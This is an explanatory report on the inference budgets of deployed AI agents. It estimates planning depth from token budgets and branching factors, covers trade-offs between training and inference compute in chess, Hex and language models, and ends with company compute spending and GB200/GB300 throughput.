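# How much deliberation a deployed AI agent can afford: inference budgets and the cost of planning

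## The quantities to estimate: tokens, states and planning steps

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most current agents run on a large language model, which writes text that a surrounding program turns into actions such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command in a terminal. Before any action, the agent can think further or act immediately. Thinking uses computation, which costs money, and the world may change in the meantime, so the agent has to stop thinking at some point. Given a budget, how many alternatives can it compare before it acts, and how far ahead can it plan?

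Deliberation is the computation an agent spends comparing possible courses of action before it acts. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Computational Limits*, distinguishes perfect rationality, where the agent chooses the best action without accounting for the resources deliberation uses, from bounded rationality, where it takes the best action it can find within its limits. Its example is an agent whose answer improves in jumps while the penalty for waiting rises steadily. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and if it deliberates for more than 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its first guess.

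### Three blocks on a table

Planning researchers have long used toy blocks because they can count everything in a problem with only a few blocks. In Helmert's *B3. State-Space Search* (2026), lecture slides from the University of Basel, numbered blocks stand on a table and the agent moves one at a time, always from the top of a tower.

A state is one complete arrangement of the blocks, and the goal is the arrangement the agent must reach. An action moves a top block onto another top block or the table. In Helmert's scenario, block 3 sits on block 1 and block 2 stands beside them. The goal is a single tower with 3 at the bottom, 2 in the middle and 1 on top. The shortest plan has three moves: 3 to the table, 2 onto 3, and 1 onto 2.

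The state space is the set of all situations that can arise, which for three blocks means 13 arrangements. The formal definition in Helmert's *B1. State-Space Search* (2026) also includes the actions, their costs, the transitions between states, the starting state and the goal states. The space is usually too large to list in full, so a planner normally starts from its current state and generates other states as it searches. *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search* (Kvarnström, 2018) describes the basic step as finding which actions apply in a state and which state each one leads to. This step is called node expansion, and it is the unit for counting search work.

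Expanding the starting state gives three successors. Expanding those gives 10 sequences of two moves, and expanding again gives 31 sequences of three, only one of which ends at the goal. The planning depth, d, is the number of moves the search looks ahead. The branching factor, b, is the average number of actions to consider in each state. The 13 states have 30 moves in total, so b is about 2.3.

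The usual approximation for the size of such a search is b^d, which is rough even here. With an average branching factor of 2.3 and a depth of 3, it gives about 12 sequences, but the true count is 31. The estimate is low because the average counts all states equally, including the six complete towers that allow only one move each, while the sequences pass more often through arrangements that allow many. A branching factor of 3.1 would fit. The formula can also overestimate the search needed, because the 31 sequences can end in only 13 arrangements, and a planner that remembers the arrangements it has visited can skip the repeats.

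The numbers also depend on how one describes the problem, so a state count means little without that description. In Kvarnström's version, a robot hand picks up a block and puts it down as two separate actions. The same three blocks then have 22 reachable states and 42 transitions, so b falls to 1.9, but the three-move plan now takes six actions and b^d is about 48. Counting every combination of true and false facts in that description, including physically impossible ones, gives 524,288 states.

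Real tasks fit the assumptions of classical planning less well than blocks problems do. Helmert lists these assumptions: one agent, full knowledge of the state, a world that only the agent changes, finitely many states and actions, and actions with certain effects. Booking travel or repairing software violates most of them. The branching factor, b, is also hard to estimate for such tasks. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, warns that b can be very large in forward search because many applicable actions make no progress towards the goal. An agent with a terminal, for example, can type any command. For a language-model agent, the useful b is the number of actions it seriously considers, which is far smaller than the number it could take.

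### Answering at once, or comparing futures

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state without search. A simple policy for the blocks is to put them all on the table, then build the goal tower from the bottom up. The work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, and in Helmert's scenario the rule happens to find the three-move plan. But if block 2 already sits on block 3 and only block 1 is missing, the rule takes block 2 off and puts it back, using three moves where one would do. Guaranteeing the shortest plan is much harder (NP-complete), and nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

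Search uses computation at decision time to find what a policy misses. Chess allows a clean measurement of its effect because the same network can play with or without search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine and played it against the engine Stockfish 13 at fixed limits. Without search, playing moves straight from its policy, the network rated 1,658 Elo (a 400-point lead on this scale corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one). With 100 searches per move, each of which follows a line of play to a new position and evaluates it, the network rated 2,456. Its rating rose to 2,925 with 1,000 searches, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000.

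The first hundred searches added about 800 rating points, while the last ninety thousand added 137. Each rating is based on a hundred games and has an uncertainty of roughly 50 points either way, which is too small to change the pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows something similar in Go, where networks gained strength roughly with the logarithm of the number of positions they searched. We would expect about this from b^d, because if each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work by b, multiplying the budget by ten adds only a fixed number of moves.

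A policy can perform quite well on its own. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks that reach up to human master strength with almost no search during play, having learned by imitating players that did search. Braun's network learned the same way. Its policy was trained to match the moves that search selected, and the better policy then guided the next search to more useful lines. A good policy therefore relies to a large extent on search done during training. The imitation is incomplete, though. The largest model in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) did not fully close the gap to Stockfish 16, the engine whose evaluations it learned from.

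Deployed agents mix acting directly with planning. A language model can produce a sensible next action immediately, as a policy does, or first write out a comparison of options. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play a Minecraft-like survival game and find its way through a graph it could see only locally, with instructions to write a plan at every step, at fixed intervals, or never. Planning at intervals beat both extremes. Longer plans use more tokens and so cost more. But more deliberation can make an agent worse even when tokens are free, because an agent that constantly replans with imperfect plans behaves unstably, dropping half-finished plans and doubling back.

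### Tokens and FLOP

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are roughly a short word or part of one. The hardware's arithmetic is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication. Training compute is the arithmetic used to produce a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference compute is the arithmetic used to run the trained model, including for an agent's deliberation.

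A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used for a given token, since many large models send each token through only part of the network. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains the factor of 2 as one multiplication and one addition per active weight. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 200 billion FLOP per token, so 10^18 FLOP is enough for about 5 million tokens.

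The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The paper also puts training at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. The figure of 2 leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which require substantial computation when the text is long.

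### What the budget buys

Let T be the agent's token budget for deliberation and k the number of tokens it spends on one node expansion. It can then afford

N = T/k

node expansions. A full search to depth d needs about b^d. The agent can search fully to the depth at which the two are equal, which is d = log(T/k) / log(b).

For a language model, expanding a node means writing down which actions are open and what each would lead to. With three blocks that might take a few dozen tokens. With a half-repaired piece of software, just describing the state could take thousands. Taking k as 100 for the sake of illustration, the depths come out like this:

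| Token budget T | Expansions N | Depth if b = 3 | Depth if b = 10 | Depth if b = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, and calculates that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If an agent spent all of them on exhaustive search with ten options at every step, it would search between four and five steps ahead.

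All four quantities need estimating, but errors in some matter more than errors in others. If T or k is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of steps the agent can plan ahead changes by one at b = 10. Getting b wrong is worse. With 10,000 expansions, the agent can plan eight steps ahead if it has three options per step, but fewer than three steps if it has thirty. And if the task needs a plan two steps longer than estimated, the search takes a hundred times as many tokens at b = 10.

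The comparison is a rough estimate. It assumes exhaustive search, which a sensible planner avoids where it can. A heuristic, meaning a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, lets the planner ignore most branches. Also, k covers only what the model writes. A model may weigh several options while computing a single token, without showing this in the text, or it may write out the same comparison three times. Still, the formula indicates roughly which plans are out of reach for brute force and would require a good policy, a good heuristic or a better description of the problem.

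### Tokens that go on deciding

T is also much smaller than the number of tokens billed. Agents commonly work in a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, and at every turn the program sends the model the whole history so far. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) therefore counts input tokens cumulatively over all calls, and separately from output tokens, which the model writes, and observation tokens, which the tools return.

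Suppose an agent starts with a task description of 1,000 tokens and takes 30 turns, in each of which the model writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 back from its tools. By the end, the model has written 15,000 tokens and the tools have returned 45,000, but the total input is 900,000 tokens because the model rereads the whole history on every turn. These figures are invented, but the ratio of input to output, 60 to 1, is ordinary. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open models through five sets of agent tasks and found mean ratios from 54 to 560. Rereading isn't deliberation, though it is far cheaper per token than writing because providers can store the processed history and reuse it.

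Only part of what the model writes is deliberation. Yuan and colleagues split the output into thinking, messages and tool calls, and found that with reasoning switched on, thinking made up between 29% and 68% of it, depending on the model and the task. If the share is 40%, the agent in the example produces 6,000 thinking tokens, under 1% of the 915,000 it processes. Over 30 turns, that is 200 tokens per decision, enough for two expansions at 100 tokens each, so an agent like this relies mostly on its policy rather than on planning.

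The labels are only a proxy for deliberation, since some thinking tokens restate what the agent has just read and some tool calls help it search among possible actions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, divided the coding runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into phases. Setup, which includes planning, took 10% of the rounds, and exploring the code took another 30%. An agent that opens a file to see whether a fix could go there is comparing courses of action by inspecting the code instead of imagining the result.

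Reducing an agent's thinking can also increase the number of turns it takes. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues' Gemma model averaged 18 turns with thinking on and 109 with it off, largely because the version without thinking kept retrying file edits that failed 95% of the time. They saw a loop that bad in only one combination of model and tasks, but it shows that using few thinking tokens doesn't guarantee that an agent will be cheap to run.

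## How compute is divided between training and inference

An agent's token budget comes out of the compute that its developer sets aside for running models, and the same chips could be training the next model. Training and inference are also partly interchangeable, since a developer can often get the same quality of answer either by training the model more or by letting it compute more each time someone uses it. The cheapest division depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute.

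A single use of a model takes very little compute compared with training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 to produce one token, so training it took as much compute as producing a trillion tokens. Popular models can produce that many tokens quickly. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imagine 300 million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day, or 110 trillion tokens a year. Running a model of GPT-3's size for them for a year would take about ten times as much compute as training it well.

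### Ways to trade one for the other

One method is to train a smaller model for longer. A language model's prediction error falls with its number of parameters, P, and with the number of tokens it trains on, D, roughly as

error = E + A/P^p + B/D^q

where E, A, B, p and q are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. Training costs about 6PD FLOP and each token of use about 2P. A developer who halves P, and raises D until the error is back where it was, gets a model that costs half as much to run. For a fixed training budget, the error is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model of 2022. Training past that ratio, or overtraining, wastes training compute but saves inference compute for as long as people use the model.

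Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that overtraining can cut inference compute by a factor of about five (0.7 orders of magnitude) in exchange for about sixteen times as much training compute (1.2 orders of magnitude). The model is five times smaller and trains on eighty times as much text. Shrinking it further takes steeply more training compute, because the loss term A/P^p depends only on the model's size and more text can't reduce it. Developers can also get a smaller model by pruning, which means training the full model, deleting the weights closest to zero and retraining the rest. Deleting 20% of the remaining weights per round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

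Repeated sampling instead uses a weaker model that makes many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. At s = 5% and n = 50, that is 92%. The success rate is lower on real sets of problems because some problems are harder than others. If the model has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but fifty attempts solve only about half the problems. Repeated sampling also requires a way to recognise a correct attempt. This takes little effort when automatic tests can check a program or a computer can check a proof, but it takes a lot of effort in most other work.

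Tree search and chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer) also use extra inference compute to improve a given model's performance. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate ranges for all of these techniques except chain of thought, for which they found too little data. A range ends where a developer would have to add more than six units of one kind of compute to save one unit of the other.

| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | As scale increases | Where models stood in 2023 |
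|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | No change | Little training |
| Tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Vanishes near perfect play | Mixed |
| Pruning | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | Grows slightly | Little training |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Grows | Little inference |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | No change | Little inference |
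| Chain of thought | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Little inference |

The row for cheap checks has the weakest evidence. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated it over twice the range of their data, and the gains levelled off on an easier set of mathematics problems. The last column is also dated. Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models that routinely write long chains of thought, which on some science and mathematics tests improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

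"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" gives a rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Combining two techniques can give a range equal to the sum of their separate ranges, as it did for overtraining and tree search in the one case the paper could measure. The paper predicts a smaller benefit from combining techniques that work in the same way, such as overtraining and pruning, which both shrink the model. It puts the limit for combinations at two to three orders of magnitude, unless answers can be checked with little compute.

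### An exchange rate from Hex

That case comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their two sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. AlphaZero runs a tree search guided by the network at every move, and the network then learns from the moves the search selected, as Braun's chess network did.

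Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, with 1,024 matches per pair. To fix the Elo scale, he played the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Ten times as much training compute raised a network's rating by about 500 Elo points until it approached perfect play. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

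All the networks had trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then had networks for the 9×9 board play with searches of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training compute, he could use about 15 times less compute during play and keep the same rating, until the search was down to a single position. He had expected that matching the gains from training would take much less compute during play. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

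When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, they found that the exchange rate depends on how good the player already is. For weak players, 1 OOM of training replaced about 1.6 OOM of search. Near perfect play, it took 1.6 OOM of training to replace 1.1 OOM of search. Larger networks could not reach perfect play without searching, so there was no exchange rate at that level. Evidence from other games is thinner. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports Jones's finding about training but doesn't test the exchange rate. Hex also has exact rules that a program can simulate perfectly, an advantage that an agent repairing software or booking travel doesn't have.

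### The cheapest split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the observation that training and inference were using about the same amount of compute, although one might expect either to far exceed the other. OpenAI was then generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. The rate at which training compute can be traded for inference compute may explain the similarity.

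Let X be the compute for training a model and Y the compute for all the use people make of it. Suppose that β OOM more training lets the developer cut inference by α OOM with no change in quality. The developer can then choose any number t and use

training: X · 10^(βt)

inference: Y · 10^(−αt)

and users will notice no difference. The cheapest choice is the one with the lowest sum. If X and Y are already the cheapest pair, a very small change in t leaves the sum where it is, so the derivative at t = 0 has to be zero:

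ln(10) · (βX − αY) = 0

This gives βX = αY, and training's share of the total is

X / (X + Y) = α / (α + β)

A small shift toward more training raises training compute in proportion to β and lowers inference compute in proportion to α. Total compute is lowest where the increase equals the decrease, because the total rises on either side of that point.

Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and the two can be exchanged evenly (α = β = 1). Using ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute lowers the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 10 + 10 = 20. Another step of the same size would raise it back to 100 + 1 = 101. The even split uses the least compute, about a fifth of the original total.

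If increasing training compute by one order of magnitude (OOM) lets a developer cut inference compute by two OOM without losing quality, total compute is lowest when training gets two-thirds of it. In Epoch AI's example, a developer instead divides 300 zettaFLOP evenly. Raising training by 0.1 OOM and cutting inference by 0.2 OOM would lower the total to 283 zettaFLOP at the same quality. That is almost exactly the minimum, so the even split wastes only about 6%. When the exchange rate is one OOM for one OOM, using four times as much compute on one side as on the other takes 25% more in total than the best split, and using nine times as much takes 67% more. Developers lose little by missing the optimum somewhat, so we should expect their allocations to scatter around it.

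The result also isn't very sensitive to the exchange rate. Putting the ranges from Villalobos and Atkinson's table into the formula gives training 37% of the total with overtraining, 50% with tree search or pruning, and 59% or 67% with repeated sampling, depending on how easily the outputs can be checked. Jones's rate gives 54%. These rates are averages over whole ranges, while the formula requires the rate at the developer's current position. But one side would be more than ten times the other only if 1 OOM of training replaced less than 0.1 or more than 10 OOM of inference, and no rate in the table is close to either threshold.

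The number of users matters as much to an agent's budget as the split between training and inference. At an even exchange rate, quality depends on training compute multiplied by compute per request. If requests grow tenfold and quality is to stay the same, the developer minimizes total compute by training with about 3.2 times as much and cutting compute per request by the same factor. The more popular a model is, the more its developer should rely on what the model has learned and the less on deliberation. Villalobos and Atkinson expected this in 2023, predicting that companies would offer the public versions that are cheap to run and keep stronger, more expensive ones for themselves or a few customers.

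The derivation fails when a developer can no longer trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. A Hex player can't search fewer than one position, and an overtrained model can't shrink indefinitely. If a developer has used every known way of reducing inference compute and demand is still enormous, inference will take most of the compute. If a model has few users, the developer would prefer to train less and sample more, but extra samples eventually stop helping, so training still takes the larger share. The argument also assumes that the developer knows future demand, that compute costs the same now and later, and that chips handle training and inference equally well. Epoch AI considers these assumptions smaller problems.

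### Exchange rates for current language models

Most of those ranges are based on models from 2022 or earlier. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used the published scores of recent models to look for the exchange rate between training and inference compute. He wanted to know whether developers could get around an international limit on training compute by using more inference. He did this work as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants such a limit.

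He reports that reducing training compute by 1 order of magnitude (OOM) requires roughly 1.4 OOM more inference compute, but his figures give a lower number. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the better-trained group of models reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens. A group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, 14 times as many, or 1.16 OOM more. These figures count tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If a tenth of the training compute goes with a model about three times smaller, as it would at the Chinchilla ratio, the 14-fold increase in tokens is only a 4.5-fold increase in FLOP, or 0.66 OOM.

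This hardly affects the split, since rates of 1.4, 1.16 and 0.66 give training 58%, 54% and 40% of the total. A more serious weakness is that he compared groups of models released at different times, so some of the difference may come from better methods instead of more compute.

The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, and it scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools. So on some hard tasks, training makes inference more productive, and a developer can't expect a less trained model to catch up just by thinking for longer. Every group of models he examined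 reached a point where more tokens stopped helping.

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of mixed release dates, but so far they have used only small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask what kind of model a developer who plans to sample many answers should train. They used 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 they overtrained themselves, and gave each the same inference budget. Small models use less compute per answer, so they get more attempts.

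With 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 for inference, a model of 37 million parameters gets 27 attempts and one of 901 million gets one. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the small overtrained model found the correct answer 57.9% of the time, against 18.4% for the large one trained near the Chinchilla ratio. The best overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks, though on some of them both scores were close to zero. When Roberts and colleagues trained the models further on three of the tasks, the ideal amount of overtraining fell somewhat, but the best overtrained model still scored higher on all three.

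These percentages count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that recognising the correct answer takes no compute. Roberts and colleagues also fix the training and inference budgets separately, so their results don't show how to divide a total between the two. The results do show that overtraining and sampling work well together, because a smaller model uses less compute per attempt and longer training makes up for part of the resulting loss in quality.

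Developers were overtraining models long before this. Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023) was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 890, or 14 and 44 times the Chinchilla ratio. (Roberts and colleagues report 290 and 890 as multiples of the ratio, but they are tokens per parameter.) According to Ruiloba Portilla, model size relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size has been falling by about half every 15 months. We would expect this if developers foresaw heavy use.

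### What companies spend

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, and those that do usually report it in dollars. The available figures separate research and development (R&D) from inference for customers. R&D includes much more than training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 are 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, failed ideas and unreleased models.

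| Company and period | R&D compute | of which final training runs | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $0.5 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | about $32 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | about $23 million | $9 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |

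The OpenAI inference figure is the $6.8 billion in cloud spending that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives for that year, minus R&D. Epoch AI took the Chinese companies' R&D and inference figures from their listing documents and Anthropic's from press reports, which it treats as somewhat speculative. The final-run figures for MiniMax and Z.ai use percentages that Denain and Wu calculated for slightly different periods.

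Whether the spending fits the derivation depends on what counts as training. If only final runs count, training costs ranged from about a quarter of inference costs (OpenAI) to two and a half times as much (Z.ai), which is within the predicted order of magnitude. If all R&D counts, Z.ai spent twenty times as much on training as on inference, which is outside the predicted range.

The derivation leaves out experiments. If they cost the same whatever the size of the final run, they drop out of the calculation, and spending on the final run should be comparable to spending on inference. If they grow in proportion to the final run, so that each dollar of final training requires another nine dollars of experiments, training is effectively ten times as expensive, and the same algebra gives the share α/(α + β) to R&D as a whole. The real relationship is probably between these two cases, since a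 larger run justifies more preparation but many experiments are useful at any size. Data from three companies isn't enough to determine which case is closer.

Growth also raises R&D's share of current spending, because a company that trains a model this year will serve it mostly next year, to many more customers. A fair comparison would set the training spending against that later inference spending. The unit of measurement also matters. Final training runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of R&D in FLOP than in dollars.

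Among the largest companies, inference's share of compute has risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger part in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports, and disclosed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost of serving paying customers at $2.4 billion of that, or 27% at most, down from 44% a year before. The outlet estimates that free access cost up to another $0.6 billion. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and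 Anthropic's own use of its models.

According to the filing, Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it had. Supply therefore limited serving, so 27% should not be taken as the share Anthropic considers ideal. Later figures give only totals. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that $5 billion of short-term capacity was a main reason for that quarter's operating loss. Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved, which suggests that the share for customers may have risen again.

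Epoch AI measures each developer's fleet in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. Its September estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These estimates are quite uncertain, especially DeepMind's, which ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. For a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, it is reasonable to assume that between a quarter and a half of the fleet serves customers. That twofold range makes little difference to how far an agent can plan, because with ten options at each step, doubling its tokens lets it search less than a third of a step further.

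### When training consists of running the model

Training and inference were easier to separate when models trained only on text that people had already written. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference, with the same reasoning and tool calls as in deployment, but companies count them as training.

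When a model trains on its own output, the share of compute that counts as inference depends on whether it includes every forward pass or only the writing of text. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, including 2 for another forward pass. If the model learns from everything it writes, forward passes make up half of the arithmetic and writing makes up a quarter. If the developer keeps one attempt in four, writing rises to 57%. Writing takes an even larger share of hardware time, because chips run further below their peak speed when they generate text. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in ordinary training and considerably less in reinforcement learning, which they call "inference-heavy".

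Developers have to decide how much to sample during training as well as after it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of sampling in reinforcement learning for language models, found that the best amount depends on the number of training problems. With 6,000 problems, results kept improving up to the largest sampling setting, 512. With only 500, they stopped improving at 256, and more sampling made the model overfit, meaning it became too specialised in the problems it had practised on.

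Nearly all the compute used to train AlphaZero goes to running the model. Jones's networks evaluated 64 positions to choose each move in training, while learning from that move takes about as much compute as three evaluations. If the network learns from each position once, the search takes roughly 95% of the arithmetic. This search is done once, during training, and the resulting policy needs much less search during play.

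The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that language-model developers could let a model reason at length, train a new model of similar size to reach the same answers directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies do this, but he found that it is getting cheaper to try. The cost of running one standard collection of tests at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, and the cost of generating reasoning to train on should fall with it.

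## Estimating how many tokens one agent can have

Hardware, money and time each limit the number of tokens an agent can use, and its budget is whichever limit is lowest. For an agent that works for t seconds,

T = min( C·t/n , M/p , s·r·t )

C is the number of output tokens per second that the available chips can produce, and n is the number of agents sharing them. M is the amount of money someone will pay, and p is the price per output token, including the cost of the input that goes with it. The agent runs s streams of text at once, each at r tokens per second.

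Here T counts everything the agent writes, so only part of it goes to deliberation.

### What the hardware can produce

Epoch AI estimated C in May 2026 by calculating how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, the GB200 and GB300, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. This open model from Moonshot has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, and together they provide about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI assumed that all the chips sit in racks of 72, that each answer is 1,000 tokens long and that users want at least 35 tokens per second.

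A request has two stages. During prefill, the model reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the cache for each one. In both stages, the chips have to do arithmetic and move data from memory. The arithmetic and data movement can happen at the same time, so Epoch AI counts only the slower of the two.

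Suppose a GB200 rack handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 input tokens. Prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token accounts for 0.7 milliseconds of this (2 × 32 billion × 8,000 FLOP at the rack's peak speed of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second). Moving data takes far less time because the rack loads the weights once for the entire batch.

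Decoding needs less arithmetic but moves much more data. For every token it writes, the rack has to load all 500 gigabytes of weights again, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. Over 1,000 tokens, this takes 868 milliseconds, regardless of how many requests the rack processes together. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds to that total for reading its own cache and another 0.5 for arithmetic.

While the rack waits for data during decoding, it can use its idle processors to start reading the next batch. A full cycle then takes

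max( 1.5B , 869 + 0.5B ) milliseconds

The two terms are equal at about 870 requests. Below that number, an extra request costs little because the rack has to load the weights anyway. Above it, the rack's total output stops growing, and each extra request slows down all the others:

| Requests at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second per request | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
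| 87 | 0.9 seconds | 1,100 | 95,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 13 seconds | 77 | 667,000 |

Providers can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size. Because it doesn't speed up prefill, total output at most about doubles.

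Real racks fall short of these speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI used 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs come from InferenceX, a benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis writes in *About InferenceX* that the benchmark covers both fixed-length requests and long coding sessions. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

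Dividing the worldwide totals by 35 tokens per second gives the number of agents that could write continuously:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Before the correction, the calculation overestimated the speeds in the test runs by a factor of five on average, but by less in the runs with the highest output. Even those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the totals are an extrapolation.

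The calculation may also undervalue newer chips. SemiAnalysis's *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 produced up to 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 when running a DeepSeek model. Differences in arithmetic and memory speed alone would allow only 1.25 times as many. SemiAnalysis attributes the rest to the GB300's larger memory, which lets operators divide the work among the chips in ways that don't fit on a GB200.

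### Why long contexts cost so much

Going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of input makes each request 16 times longer but cuts total output by a factor of 40. If every input token took the same amount of work, output would fall by a factor of about 16. But attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic it requires grows with the square of the length, in this case 256 times. Attention therefore goes from a small part of the work with short inputs to the largest part with long ones.

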